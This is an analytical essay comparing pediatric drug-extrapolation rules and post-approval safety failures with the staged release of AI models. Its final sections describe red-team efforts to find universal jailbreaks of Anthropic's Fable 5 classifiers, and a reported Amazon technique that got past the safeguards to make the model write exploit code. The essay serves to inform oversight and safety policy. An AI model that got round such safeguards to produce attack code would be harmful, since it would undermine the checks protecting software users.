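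This caution made sense. Whether a drug works is a fairly narrow question, such as whether it reduces seizures, but harm can occur in any part of the body, including in processes that adults no longer go through. Corticosteroids, for example, can slow the growth of children who haven't reached puberty. No adult trial, however large, could reveal this, because adults have stopped growing. A drug may also have different side effects while a child's organs and receptors are still developing. Some medicines had already harmed children in ways that the adult data had not shown.

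For harms like slowed growth, only the children in the study count towards the rule of three, no matter how many adults have already taken the drug.

E11A now lets companies extrapolate safety too, again as a matter of degree. They can use what they know from adults, older children or similar drugs to decide which safety data they still need. In some cases they need none beyond what they collect while studying the dose or the benefit. The guideline discourages arbitrary sample sizes, so a company has to explain why it is studying enough children to assess the remaining risks. Companies may collect some of the data after approval, especially on harms that take years to appear.

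Regulators should consider asking for more safety data when a drug belongs to a new class, has known age-related risks, has only a small gap between an effective dose and a harmful one, or caused a serious problem in adults that would matter especially in children.

### How borrowing adult data can hide a difference

Companies can also include adult results in the statistical analysis of a study in children, which statisticians call borrowing. E11A discusses borrowing mainly as a way to show that a drug works. The made-up example below applies it to a harm, because the danger of borrowing too much is easier to see there.

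Suppose that 10 of 1,000 adults (1%) and 4 of 100 adolescents (4%) had a serious reaction. If the true rate for adolescents were also 1%, a group of 100 would have four or more cases only about 2% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that adolescents are at greater risk, although four cases are too few to say how much greater.

Researchers can combine the groups with a power prior, which gives each adult a weight w between 0 (ignore the adults) and 1 (count an adult the same as an adolescent). The name comes from raising the likelihood of the adult data to the power w. For yes-or-no outcomes, this means multiplying the adult counts by w. *Handling Poor Accrual in Pediatric Trials*, a simulation study, uses the same formula and, as here, starts from a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before anyone sees the data.

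Let x be the number of cases among n adolescents, and y the number among m adults. The adults and the uniform prior together give a Beta(1 + wy, 1 + w(m − y)) distribution for the unknown rate. Adding the adolescents gives Beta(1 + wy + x, 1 + w(m − y) + n − x), and the mean of this distribution is the estimate:

estimated rate = (1 + x + wy) / (2 + n + wm)

The 1 and the 2 come from the uniform prior, which works like two extra people, one of whom had a reaction. That is why the estimate with no borrowing is 4.9% instead of the observed 4%. The last column shows the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, if the assumptions are right.

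| Weight on adults (w) | The 1,000 adults count as | Calculation | Estimated adolescent rate | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 people | 5 / 102 | 4.9% | 1.6% to 9.8% |
| 0.1 | 100 people | 6 / 202 | 3.0% | 1.1% to 5.7% |
| 1 | 1,000 people | 15 / 1,102 | 1.4% | 0.8% to 2.1% |

The estimate looks most precise at full weight, but its range excludes the 4% that the researchers observed in adolescents, because the adult data far outweigh the adolescent data. If the company had required an estimate below 2% to go ahead, the drug would have passed at full weight and failed at a weight of 0.1. Even with reactions in 11 of the 100 adolescents, the estimate at full weight would still have been just under 2%.

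Researchers can expose this with a tipping-point analysis, in which they vary the weight given to the adult data to see where the conclusion changes. Here it changes at about 0.3. Anyone who wants to go ahead would have to argue that data from one adult should count at least 0.3 times as much as data from one adolescent, which is hard to defend when the adolescents' own results point the other way. E11A also calls for companies to always report an analysis of the children's data alone.

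Even a small weight isn't safe if the adult group is large enough. Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another*, note that the borrowed data's influence grows with the weight times the sample size, so a large source can dominate the estimate even when the two groups conflict. If the example had a million adults with the same 1% rate, a weight of 0.1 would count them as 100,000 people, and the estimate for adolescents would fall to 1.0%. Chatbot companies have adult data on about this scale.

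Some methods are designed to reduce borrowing automatically when the groups disagree. In a mixture prior, researchers assign initial probabilities to two possibilities, for example 50% that adolescents have the same rate as adults and 50% that the adult data are irrelevant. The adolescents' results then change these probabilities, but they can favor the adult rate even when the groups differ. If the second possibility treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the probability that adolescents are like adults rises to about 70%, and the estimate is 2.4%. This happens because four cases in 100 are unlikely at the adult rate, but even less likely under a prior that gives as much weight to rates like 50% or 80% as to low ones. If the second possibility covers only rates from 0% to 10%, the probability that adolescents are like adults drops to about 20%, and the estimate rises to 4.1%.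 E11A warns against making the alternative too wide, largely for this reason.

Wang and colleagues found 218 extrapolation methods in 159 papers, so a company that chose its method after seeing the data could probably find one that gave the answer it wanted. Regulators want companies to choose beforehand. But an update to *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials*, a 2026 review, found nine more articles, many of which didn't report the settings that controlled the borrowing. Most of the rest reported the settings without justifying them.

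Borrowing adult data works better when the adults' and children's results agree. Belimumab, a drug for the immune disease lupus, was tested in a trial of only about 90 children, and borrowing from two adult trials supported its US approval for children (*Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials*). The adult trials had 548 and 577 patients, and their estimates of the benefit were similar to the children's but much more precise, according to a reanalysis in *ANPP* (2024). The adult data therefore mostly reduced the uncertainty without changing the estimated benefit much. FDA still warns, in its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), that undiscounted adult data "would often overwhelm the pediatric data" whatever the children's results.

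### Applying the framework to chatbots

E11A is about medicines, so it applies to AI only by analogy. It could help a company decide which results from adult users it can rely on before opening a chatbot to teenagers.

| In a drug study | A possible counterpart for a chatbot |
| --- | --- |
| Disease | The need or problem that brings someone to the chatbot |
| Exposure | What the user gets from it: how long they talk, what it tells them, and which features they use |
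| Response | What the user believes, feels and does as a result |

Factual error rates are probably the easiest result to extend from adults to teenagers. If a model gets 2% of chemistry questions wrong when adults ask them, it should get about the same share wrong when teenagers ask the same questions, because the errors come from the model. Teenagers may ask different questions or word them differently, but the company can measure the effect without involving any children by running a large sample of typical teenage questions through the model. This is the closest equivalent to exposure matching, because the company checks that teenagers would get answers as accurate as those adults get.

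Findings about the harm those errors cause adults are harder to extend to children. An adult may notice that a recommended painkiller dose is absurd when a 13-year-old wouldn't. In the table's terms, the exposure is the same but the expected response is different, as in the study by Kempermann and colleagues.

Findings about attachment to chatbots are much harder to extrapolate from adults to children. Most adults made friends and had relationships before they talked to a chatbot, while a 14-year-old is still learning how to do both. Studies of adults can't show whether heavy use interferes with that learning, just as adult trials can't show slowed growth, because in adults the process is already over.

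Exposure matching also fails for chatbots because users decide how long to talk, whereas a doctor sets the dose of a drug. Someone who gets attached will probably talk more, so the response can change the exposure. A company could cap teenagers' time at the adult average, but that wouldn't show that the same amount of use affects both groups in the same way.

Adults and teenagers may differ just as much in how they react to crisis advice. A chatbot might reasonably tell a suicidal adult to phone a relative or go to a hospital, but a teenager may be afraid of that relative or unable to get to a hospital without telling a parent. A study in which most adults followed the advice would be weak evidence about whether teenagers follow it, or what happens to them when they do.

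The dilated cardiomyopathy example suggests using a better reference group than adults in general. For 17-year-olds, this might be 18- and 19-year-olds who still live with their parents. A company could check whether problems become more common as users get younger, from age 25 down to 18. If they do, the adult average would probably underestimate the risk at 16. With parents' permission, the company could also test the model with older teenagers alongside adults, instead of waiting until the adult release is over.

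In November 2025, FDA's outside advisers discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot that provides therapy to depressed adults aged 22 and over. According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the agency asked how their views would change if the manufacturer extended it to people aged 21 and under. The advisers called large, well-controlled trials by specialists critical, and said that the manufacturer should develop the device specifically for each age group. This puts therapy chatbots near the demanding end of E11A's range, where adult results save a company little work. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that the chair made clear the meeting wasn't about general-purpose chatbots. A homework helper might need much less evidence.

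There was also little evidence from adults to extrapolate from. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the agency's background paper for the meeting, reports that it had by then authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none for mental health. A company that wanted to extend an AI therapist to teenagers would first have had to show that it was safe and effective for adults.

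## Harms found only when medicines reached new groups

Regulators keep finding harms for years after they approve a medicine. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, boxed warnings added after approval (the most prominent kind on a US label), and safety communications (public notices about a risk). There were 123 of these events, including three withdrawals, and they affected 71 of the medicines (32%). The first event for each affected medicine came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

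Two later studies found a much higher share, partly because they counted more things. Their percentages were the same by coincidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed 52 cancer drugs until April 2025. The first safety action came a median of 2.2 years after approval. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* (Fan, Chan and colleagues, 2022) followed 214 drugs for rare diseases until the end of 2019.

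| Study | Medicines | Follow-up | What counted | Share affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Downing and colleagues | 222 new medicines, 2001–2010 | Median 11.7 years | Withdrawals, boxed warnings, safety communications | 32.0% |
| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–2020 | At least 4 years | The same, plus ordinary new warnings | 69.2% |
| Fan and colleagues, all events | 214 orphan drugs, 1999–2018 | Median 6.7 years | Any safety-related label change, suspension or withdrawal | 69.2% |
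| Fan and colleagues, severe events | The same 214 | Median 6.7 years | Boxed warnings, suspensions, withdrawals | 14.5% |

Most of the cancer drugs' safety actions were ordinary warnings. Six drugs got a new boxed warning, four were the subject of a safety communication, and two left the market for safety reasons. Even if these were 12 different drugs, only 23% of the cancer drugs would have met the older study's definition, though their follow-up was shorter. Only eight of the 214 orphan drugs got a boxed warning for the first time. Most of the other severe cases involved strengthening a boxed warning the drug already had.

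The totals also depend on how hard anyone looked. The FDA had required safety analyses in the follow-up studies of 13 of the cancer drugs, and 12 of those drugs later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. This is probably both because the agency asked for these analyses when it was already worried and because looking harder turns up more harm.

### Four ways to miss a harm

None of these figures shows how many patients a medicine hurt, since a warning can follow a handful of cases or thousands. They also don't show why the researchers missed the harm before approval. Lexchin (2014), in *How safe are new drugs?*, blames trials that are small and short and that enroll similar patients. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. That leaves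 at least four explanations for a late discovery:

- The group was different. The harm mostly affects a kind of patient whom the researchers left out or didn't identify.
- The sample was small. The harm affects the trial's own kind of patient, but too rarely to show up.
- The follow-up was short. The harm takes longer to develop than the trial lasted.
- Real use was unlike the trial. For example, doctors prescribe a higher dose or skip the blood tests that the trial required.

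A separate stage for vulnerable patients helps mainly when a harm was missed because the trial participants differed from the patients who later took the medicine. If the trial was too small, the remedy is a bigger trial in the same kind of people, and if the follow-up was too short, the remedy is a longer one. The cohort studies don't sort their events by cause, so we can't tell how much of the 32% staging would have prevented, and it could be a small fraction.

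Warnings added after approval often concern risks that were already partly known. In *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies*, Hagan, Ender and colleagues (2021) found 19 specific risks that the FDA had added to boxed warnings after approval. The labels had already mentioned 14 of these risks less prominently, typically for more than three years. But the study excluded antibodies that had been withdrawn, and withdrawals may come with less notice. Lexchin identified 22 drugs that were approved in Canada and later withdrawn, and half of them had received no serious safety warning before withdrawal.

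Individual cases can say more about causes than the totals do.

### Dengvaxia in children who had never had dengue

Dengue comes in four types, and a second infection with a different type is more likely to be severe than the first. Dengvaxia, made by Sanofi Pasteur, was the first licensed dengue vaccine. It protected children who had already had dengue. In children who hadn't, it seems to have acted like a silent first infection, making their first real infection more likely to be severe.

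The World Health Organization's *Background Paper on Dengue Vaccines* (2018) describes the two main trials, which enrolled more than 30,000 children aged 2 to 16 in ten countries. In the first 25 months, the vaccine cut severe dengue by 93% among those aged nine and over. But by the third year, vaccinated children aged two to five were going to hospital with dengue more often than unvaccinated children of the same age. Young children are less likely to have had dengue already, so either their age or their lack of previous infection could explain the excess. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had taken blood before vaccination from only about 2,000 children. Sanofi sought approval for ages nine and over, where no excess had appeared.

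The Philippines started vaccinating schoolchildren in April 2016. By November 2017 more than 830,000 had received at least one dose. That month Sanofi announced the results of a new antibody test on blood it had stored from all the trial participants. The blood dated from after vaccination, but the test could mostly distinguish the effects of natural infection from those of the vaccine, which allowed the company to estimate who had had dengue beforehand. WHO gives these rates of severe dengue over five years for children aged nine and over:

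| Before the trial | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had had dengue | 1.0 per 1,000 | 4.8 per 1,000 |
| Had never had dengue | 4.0 per 1,000 | 1.7 per 1,000 |

The vaccine therefore prevented 3.8 severe cases per 1,000 previously infected children and caused 2.3 per 1,000 of the others. If s is the share of children who have already had dengue, vaccinating 1,000 children changes the number of severe cases by

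2.3(1 − s) − 3.8s

This is zero when s is 2.3/6.1, or about 38%. Above that share, the vaccine reduces severe dengue overall, even though it more than doubles the risk for every child who has never had the disease. In the Philippines, an average over all the children would have looked very good. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* (Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues, 2019) assumed that 85% of them had already been infected, and estimated that the campaign would prevent about ten severe cases for each one it caused.

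At the trials' rates, the vaccine would have prevented about 2,700 severe dengue cases and caused about 290 over five years. The real numbers could be very different, because dengue rates vary a lot between places and fewer than half of the children got all three doses. About 125,000 of the children were in the group at increased risk, and nobody had tested them to find out which ones.

The evidence of harm is weaker for the ages at which the vaccine was approved. Sridhar and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Dengue Serostatus on Dengue Vaccine Safety and Efficacy*, found that among never-infected children of all ages, 3.06% of those vaccinated were hospitalized with dengue within five years, against 1.87% of the controls. Among those aged 9 to 16, the figures were 1.57% and 1.09%, and the difference was not statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of confirming the difference in severe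 cases at these ages alone, researchers would have needed about 8,400 never-infected children in each group. The case against vaccinating never-infected older children therefore also depends partly on extrapolating from younger ones.

A planned later stage would have caught this harm only if someone had first worked out who belonged in it. Never-infected children had been in the trials from the beginning, mixed in with everyone else. Taking blood from every child before the first dose would have made it possible to identify them without an extra stage.

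Sanofi would also have had to wait to see the harm. *Dengue Vaccine* (2021), from the US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, reports that among children who had never been infected with dengue, the relative risk of hospitalization was lowest in the first two years after vaccination and peaked in the third. The yearly estimates are very uncertain, but a two-year trial could easily have made the vaccine look protective for everyone.

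There were warnings, but experts disagreed about them. Scott Halstead, an American dengue researcher, argued in the journal *Vaccine* on 29 March 2016 that people who had never been infected with dengue shouldn't get Dengvaxia, according to ABS-CBN's *US-based expert forewarned govt on Dengvaxia, but DOH ignored him*. That October, in *Licensed Dengue Vaccine* (Halstead, 2016), he proposed that if children who had never been infected before vaccination later got dengue, the vaccine should be assumed to have made the illness worse unless someone proved otherwise. *Dengue vaccine: local decisions, global consequences* argued more cautiously that the trials had included too few never-infected people, for too short a time, to settle whether the vaccine was safe for them.

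In April 2016, WHO's advisers recognised that the vaccine might endanger people who had never had dengue, but as a theoretical possibility that the data didn't yet support. They suggested using the vaccine only where at least 70% of the target age group had already had dengue. WHO repeated the warning in July, but the Philippine campaign went on unchanged, as Dyer (2017) reported in *Philippines halts dengue immunisation campaign owing to safety risk*. The campaign had started right away, although new products usually took three to five years to enter the country's national programme, according to a former president of the Philippine College of Physicians quoted in Scientific American's *How the World's First Dengue Vaccination Drive Ended in Disaster*.

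In 2018 WHO's working group proposed testing people first and vaccinating only those who had already had dengue. This would have kept most of the benefit, but no rapid test had yet been licensed for the purpose, and a false positive would still expose a child to the risk.

Later work suggests that even "never infected" was too broad a category. White, Hein and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a tetravalent live dengue virus vaccine in children*, studied 222 never-infected children in Cebu, of whom 136 had received one dose before the campaign stopped. Over five years, 19.1% of the vaccinated children and 12.8% of the unvaccinated children got dengue, a difference that could be due to chance. But vaccinated children whose lasting antibodies blocked only one type of the virus had about five times the odds of getting dengue compared with unvaccinated children who were still uninfected. White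 and colleagues found no such increase in vaccinated children with antibodies against several types, or with none. The study is small and needs repeating, but it suggests a way developers could test other dengue vaccines before large numbers of children get ill.

### Antidepressants and suicidal thoughts

Doctors had prescribed modern antidepressants to children for years, mostly without specific approval, before anyone combined the results of the trials in children. *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* summarises the FDA's analysis of 24 trials with about 4,400 young patients. About 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on placebo. No patient in the trials died by suicide.

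*Effects of somatic treatments on suicidal ideation and completed suicides* cites an analysis that included more trials and found a smaller increase than the FDA's: 0.7 percentage points, or one additional young person with suicidal thoughts or an attempt for every 143 treated. The same analysis found that one young person benefited for every eight treated. The harm is nearly three times as common in the FDA's figures, so a doctor could reasonably decide differently about a mildly depressed 15-year-old depending on which figure they believed.

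In adults the effect seems to reverse with age. In 2009 the FDA's Marc Stone and colleagues published an analysis of 372 trials with almost 100,000 adults. Among those with psychiatric conditions, the odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour on an antidepressant compared with placebo were:

| Age | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 25 | 1.62 | 0.97 to 2.71 |
| 25 to 64 | 0.79 | 0.64 to 0.98 |
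| 65 and over | 0.37 | 0.18 to 0.76 |

*Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* describes a separate study that found a similar pattern for actual suicides and attempts. Risk was higher in adolescents on the most common type of antidepressant and lower in adults. A company that extrapolated from middle-aged adults would have expected the drugs to protect teenagers. The estimate for adults under 25, the adults closest in age to teenagers, would have been a useful clue.

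In this case the later stage did reveal the harm. Companies ran trials in children, largely because a 1997 US law offered them six extra months of market exclusivity if they did. But each trial was too small to establish the risk, which became clear only in a pooled analysis, and by then the drugs were widely used among teenagers. A planned stage would have needed to come before that use and to combine evidence across companies. It would still have missed some of the people who mattered most, since the trials usually excluded patients who were already suicidal.

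An earlier sign came in 1990, when psychiatrists described six adults who had become intensely preoccupied with suicide while taking fluoxetine (Prozac). An FDA panel the next year found no credible evidence that the drug was responsible. By early 2004 an FDA reviewer, Andrew Mosholder, had concluded that antidepressants raised the risk of suicidal behavior in children. The agency didn't let him present this conclusion to its outside advisers that February. It first had independent experts reclassify the cases, and their work supported his conclusion.

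### Whether the antidepressant warnings did harm

The FDA issued an advisory on antidepressants in October 2003, required a boxed warning for under-18s in 2005, and extended it to young adults up to 24 in 2007, according to Healio's *Youth suicide risk rose after FDA warned about antidepressants* (2024). The agency wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely at the start of treatment. Critics think the warnings scared doctors and families away from treatment instead.

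Soumerai and colleagues (2024), in *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, found 34 studies of the warnings' effects and kept the 11 that met their standards for research design. They concluded that the warnings may have reduced mental health care and increased both psychiatric drug poisonings and suicide deaths, according to the American Pharmacists Association's *The potential danger of unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*. Doctors monitored fewer than 5% of pediatric patients for suicidal thoughts or behaviour after the warnings, KTVZ, an Oregon television station, reported. In one study, primary care doctors diagnosed 44% fewer new cases of depression in children, according to The Hospitalist.

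Stone, Mosholder and Hammad, who worked on the FDA's own analyses, make the opposing case in *In Defense of the Boxed Warning* (2026). They were replying to Khan and colleagues, who had argued that the warning may have discouraged prescribing and so raised youth suicide, and who wanted to move the information to a less prominent part of the label. Stone and colleagues call the concern legitimate but deny that the warning killed children. They have some stake in the answer, as does Soumerai, who co-wrote an influential 2014 study that attributed a rise in poisonings to the warnings.

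The evidence that the warnings reduced diagnosis and treatment is fairly convincing, because the drop followed them closely and reversed an earlier rise. The link to deaths is much less certain. The suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 rose by 57% between 2007 and 2018, long after the first warnings, and many other things in young people's lives changed over that time. Poisonings are also an imperfect measure of suicide attempts, since some are accidents.

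If the warnings did cut treatment and barely increased monitoring, they failed at their main purpose even if they caused no deaths. Restricting a group's access to AI is also an intervention, and someone should check what its members do instead, since a teenager who can't use a chatbot might talk to a parent or to nobody.

### Spironolactone after the RALES trial

In 1999, researchers reported that spironolactone, an old and cheap diuretic, reduced deaths by 30% in patients with severe heart failure. Their trial, RALES, had 1,663 patients with an average age of 65. Spironolactone makes the body retain potassium, and too much potassium can stop the heart, so the researchers excluded patients with poor kidney function or high potassium and tested everyone's blood regularly. Serious cases of high potassium occurred in 2% of patients on the drug and 1% on placebo.

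Doctors adopted the treatment quickly. In 2004, David Juurlink and colleagues published a study of Ontario patients over 65 who had recently been in hospital with heart failure and were taking ACE inhibitors, common heart drugs that also raise potassium. The three rates in the table are per 1,000 of these patients.

| | 1994 | 2001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spironolactone prescriptions | 34 | 149 |
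| Hospital admissions for high potassium | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Deaths associated with high potassium | 0.3 | 2.0 |

Juurlink and colleagues estimated that Ontario had about 560 more admissions and 73 more deaths in hospital in 2001 than earlier trends predicted. They found no significant fall in deaths from all causes or in readmissions for heart failure, so the benefit seen in RALES wasn't visible either. The evidence is a before-and-after comparison, but the rise began right after the trial was published, and the drug would be expected to cause high potassium.

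Two of the four causes are hard to separate here. The Ontario patients were generally older and sicker than those in the trial, but their doctors may also have tested their blood less often or prescribed higher doses. A later study in Tayside, Scotland, suggests that monitoring mattered a lot. Spironolactone use rose sharply there too, but admissions for high potassium did not, and doctors were checking patients' blood more often.

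A planned stage would very probably have caught this harm. Potassium rises within days or weeks and a routine blood test detects it, so following a few hundred older patients for several months would have been enough to show a problem of this size. The side effect was already known, and the trial's entry rules showed which patients the researchers were worried about. But spironolactone had been on sale for decades, so no regulator had to approve the new use, and a journal article was enough for doctors to start prescribing the drug to a new group.

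A chatbot company could make the same mistake if it tested a companion feature while staff read the conversations every day, then released it to millions of people without that monitoring. A good test result would apply only to the feature with monitoring.

### Codeine in children who convert it unusually fast

Codeine relieves pain mainly because a liver enzyme turns some of it into morphine. People with extra copies of the enzyme's gene can make much more morphine from a normal dose, enough to slow their breathing dangerously. They make up somewhere between 1% and 7% of most populations, and a much larger share of some.

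In August 2012 the FDA announced that it was reviewing three deaths and one near-death in children aged two to five. All had taken ordinary doses of codeine after having their tonsils or adenoids removed to treat sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. In 2013 the agency added a boxed warning against using codeine after these operations. In 2017 it advised against giving codeine to any child under 12, after finding 24 deaths among children and teenagers in reports going back to 1969. The true number is almost certainly higher because doctors don't report every death, and nobody can calculate a rate from the reports because the number of children who took the drug is unknown.

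An ordinary trial in children probably wouldn't have caught this. If 3% of children convert codeine very fast, a trial of 300 would include about nine of them, and most of them would be unharmed. The deaths seem to have required a combination of the gene, a recent operation and breathing that was already poor.

A small laboratory study could have revealed the danger much sooner. In 2007 Julia Kirchheiner and colleagues gave a single dose of codeine to 12 adults with extra copies of the gene and 11 with the usual number. Those with extra copies had about 50% more morphine in their blood. Researchers had known about the extra copies since the 1990s. In 2004 doctors described an adult who nearly died from a small dose of codeine, and in 2009 they described a two-year-old who died after a tonsil operation. But codeine came into use in the 19th century, long before modern drug approval, so there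 was no review at which anyone had to put these facts together.

### RotaShield, where the trial was too small

RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, was always meant for infants and was tested on them. The FDA licensed it in August 1998. In July 1999 US health officials suspended its use after 15 reports of intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides into the next part and blocks it. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. Later estimates put the risk at about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

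The trials before approval had recorded five cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 who got a placebo. The rate was about twice as high with the vaccine, but with so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance. If the vaccine caused one additional case per 10,000 infants, it would have caused only about one of those five. To detect the risk, the developers needed a much larger trial of the same kind of infant, or a limited release in which somebody counted every case. Adding a stage for premature or sickly babies wouldn't have solved this problem.

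The warning sign still helped officials notice the problem within a year, in large part because the label listed intussusception as a possible side effect and they had asked for monitoring after approval.

There is some dispute about whether the group mattered. Lone Simonsen and colleagues argued in 2005 that most cases had occurred in infants who got their first dose after three months of age, many of them in the rush to vaccinate older babies who had missed the recommended age. If so, the way doctors used the vaccine made the harm more common. But the trials were still too small to measure the risk at any particular age.

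The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants and gave the first dose early. In one of these trials, six vaccinated infants and seven on placebo had intussusception within a month of a dose. That was good evidence against a risk as large as RotaShield's. But once millions of infants had received the new vaccines, researchers found a small increase in intussusception of roughly one to five cases per 100,000.

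## AI models released to vetted experts first

The best-known early case of releasing an AI model in stages is GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs. In February 2019 OpenAI announced it was holding back the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news or spam. It published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full one, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

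OpenAI and its research partners used the time to study the model. A survey by Cornell researchers found that people considered the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the next smaller version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low for anyone to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

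That last finding didn't prove much, because OpenAI couldn't monitor what people did with a model after they downloaded it. It also couldn't take the model back, and it didn't fully control the release schedule. In August two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the full-sized model. By 2026 the leading US companies mostly kept their best models on their own servers, so they could restrict a model even after releasing it.

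### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic's Mythos-class models, a more capable line than its Opus models, went through several changes of access in 2026.

| Date | Who could use the models | Who decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview: 11 outside launch partners and more than 40 other organisations | Anthropic |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview: about 150 more organisations | Anthropic, after working with its partners and the US government |
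| 9 June | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: existing users of Mythos Preview | Anthropic, working with the US government on Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Nobody | The US government barred foreigners, and Anthropic then closed access for everyone |
| 26 June | Mythos 5: more than 100 US institutions | US government |
| 1 July | Fable 5: the public again | The US government lifted its order, and Anthropic reopened access |
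| September | Fable 5.1: the public. Mythos 5.1: vetted US organisations | Anthropic, working with the US government on Mythos 5.1 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2: the public. Mythos 5.2: organisations that pass verification | Anthropic |

Anthropic limited the first release of Mythos Preview because the model could be used for hacking. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. The company had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available. Before releasing models of this class widely, it wanted safeguards that would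 block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test these first on a less risky Opus model. It didn't specify how well the safeguards had to work.

Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June, each of which had to meet its security requirements. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public and described the model's safeguards as robust enough. The last tests may have finished in that week, or the earlier statement may have been overcautious, but outsiders couldn't tell without a published threshold.

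Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable's main new protection is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flags one, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5, which lacks the hacking safeguards, went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

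Anthropic based its decision to release the model publicly largely on the results of attempts to break the classifiers. Outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a range of forbidden behaviour, and found none. Another outside tester sent Fable harmful hacking requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test.

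By the rule of three, if testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, finding none in 1,000 hours is still compatible with a rate of up to about three per 1,000 hours. Attackers might spend 10,000 hours between them, and at that rate they would find about 30. The real bound is probably lower because Anthropic had other testers too, but hours spent trying similar ideas count for less. The company acknowledged that it probably couldn't prevent every universal jailbreak. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch in time, and began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to help.

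Little of this evidence came from the organisations that had used Mythos Preview for two months. Their stage was useful mostly because it gave them time to fix software. That benefit was limited, since Anthropic reported that people were now finding flaws faster than they could check and repair them.

### The export control order

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after the public release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) attributed the order to the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone, including the security teams it had already vetted.

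A company could face the same problem with age. If a government ordered it to exclude everyone under 18 within hours, and it had no reliable age check, it would have to either break the order or close the product to adults as well. A company that wants to treat groups differently therefore has to build a way to tell them apart in advance.

The government gave no specific reasons in its letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested older and weaker models, several found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code.

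If that is right, the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but its comparison is specific enough for others to check. It also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government's best defence is probably that officials who hear of a bypass three days after launch can't yet know how much it unlocks, and that a pause is easier to undo than a successful attack. This is a better argument for a short pause for everyone than for a ban on foreigners, since an American could use the same jailbreak.

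Neither side had a stopping rule like those drug researchers write before a trial. Anthropic argued that if regulators recalled a model over every narrow jailbreak, companies could hardly release any new frontier models. It supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Mythos 5, the riskier version, returned first because the government knew who would be using it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rescinded the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable 5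 returned the next day.

The main change to Fable was a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to tell it quickly about serious jailbreaks.

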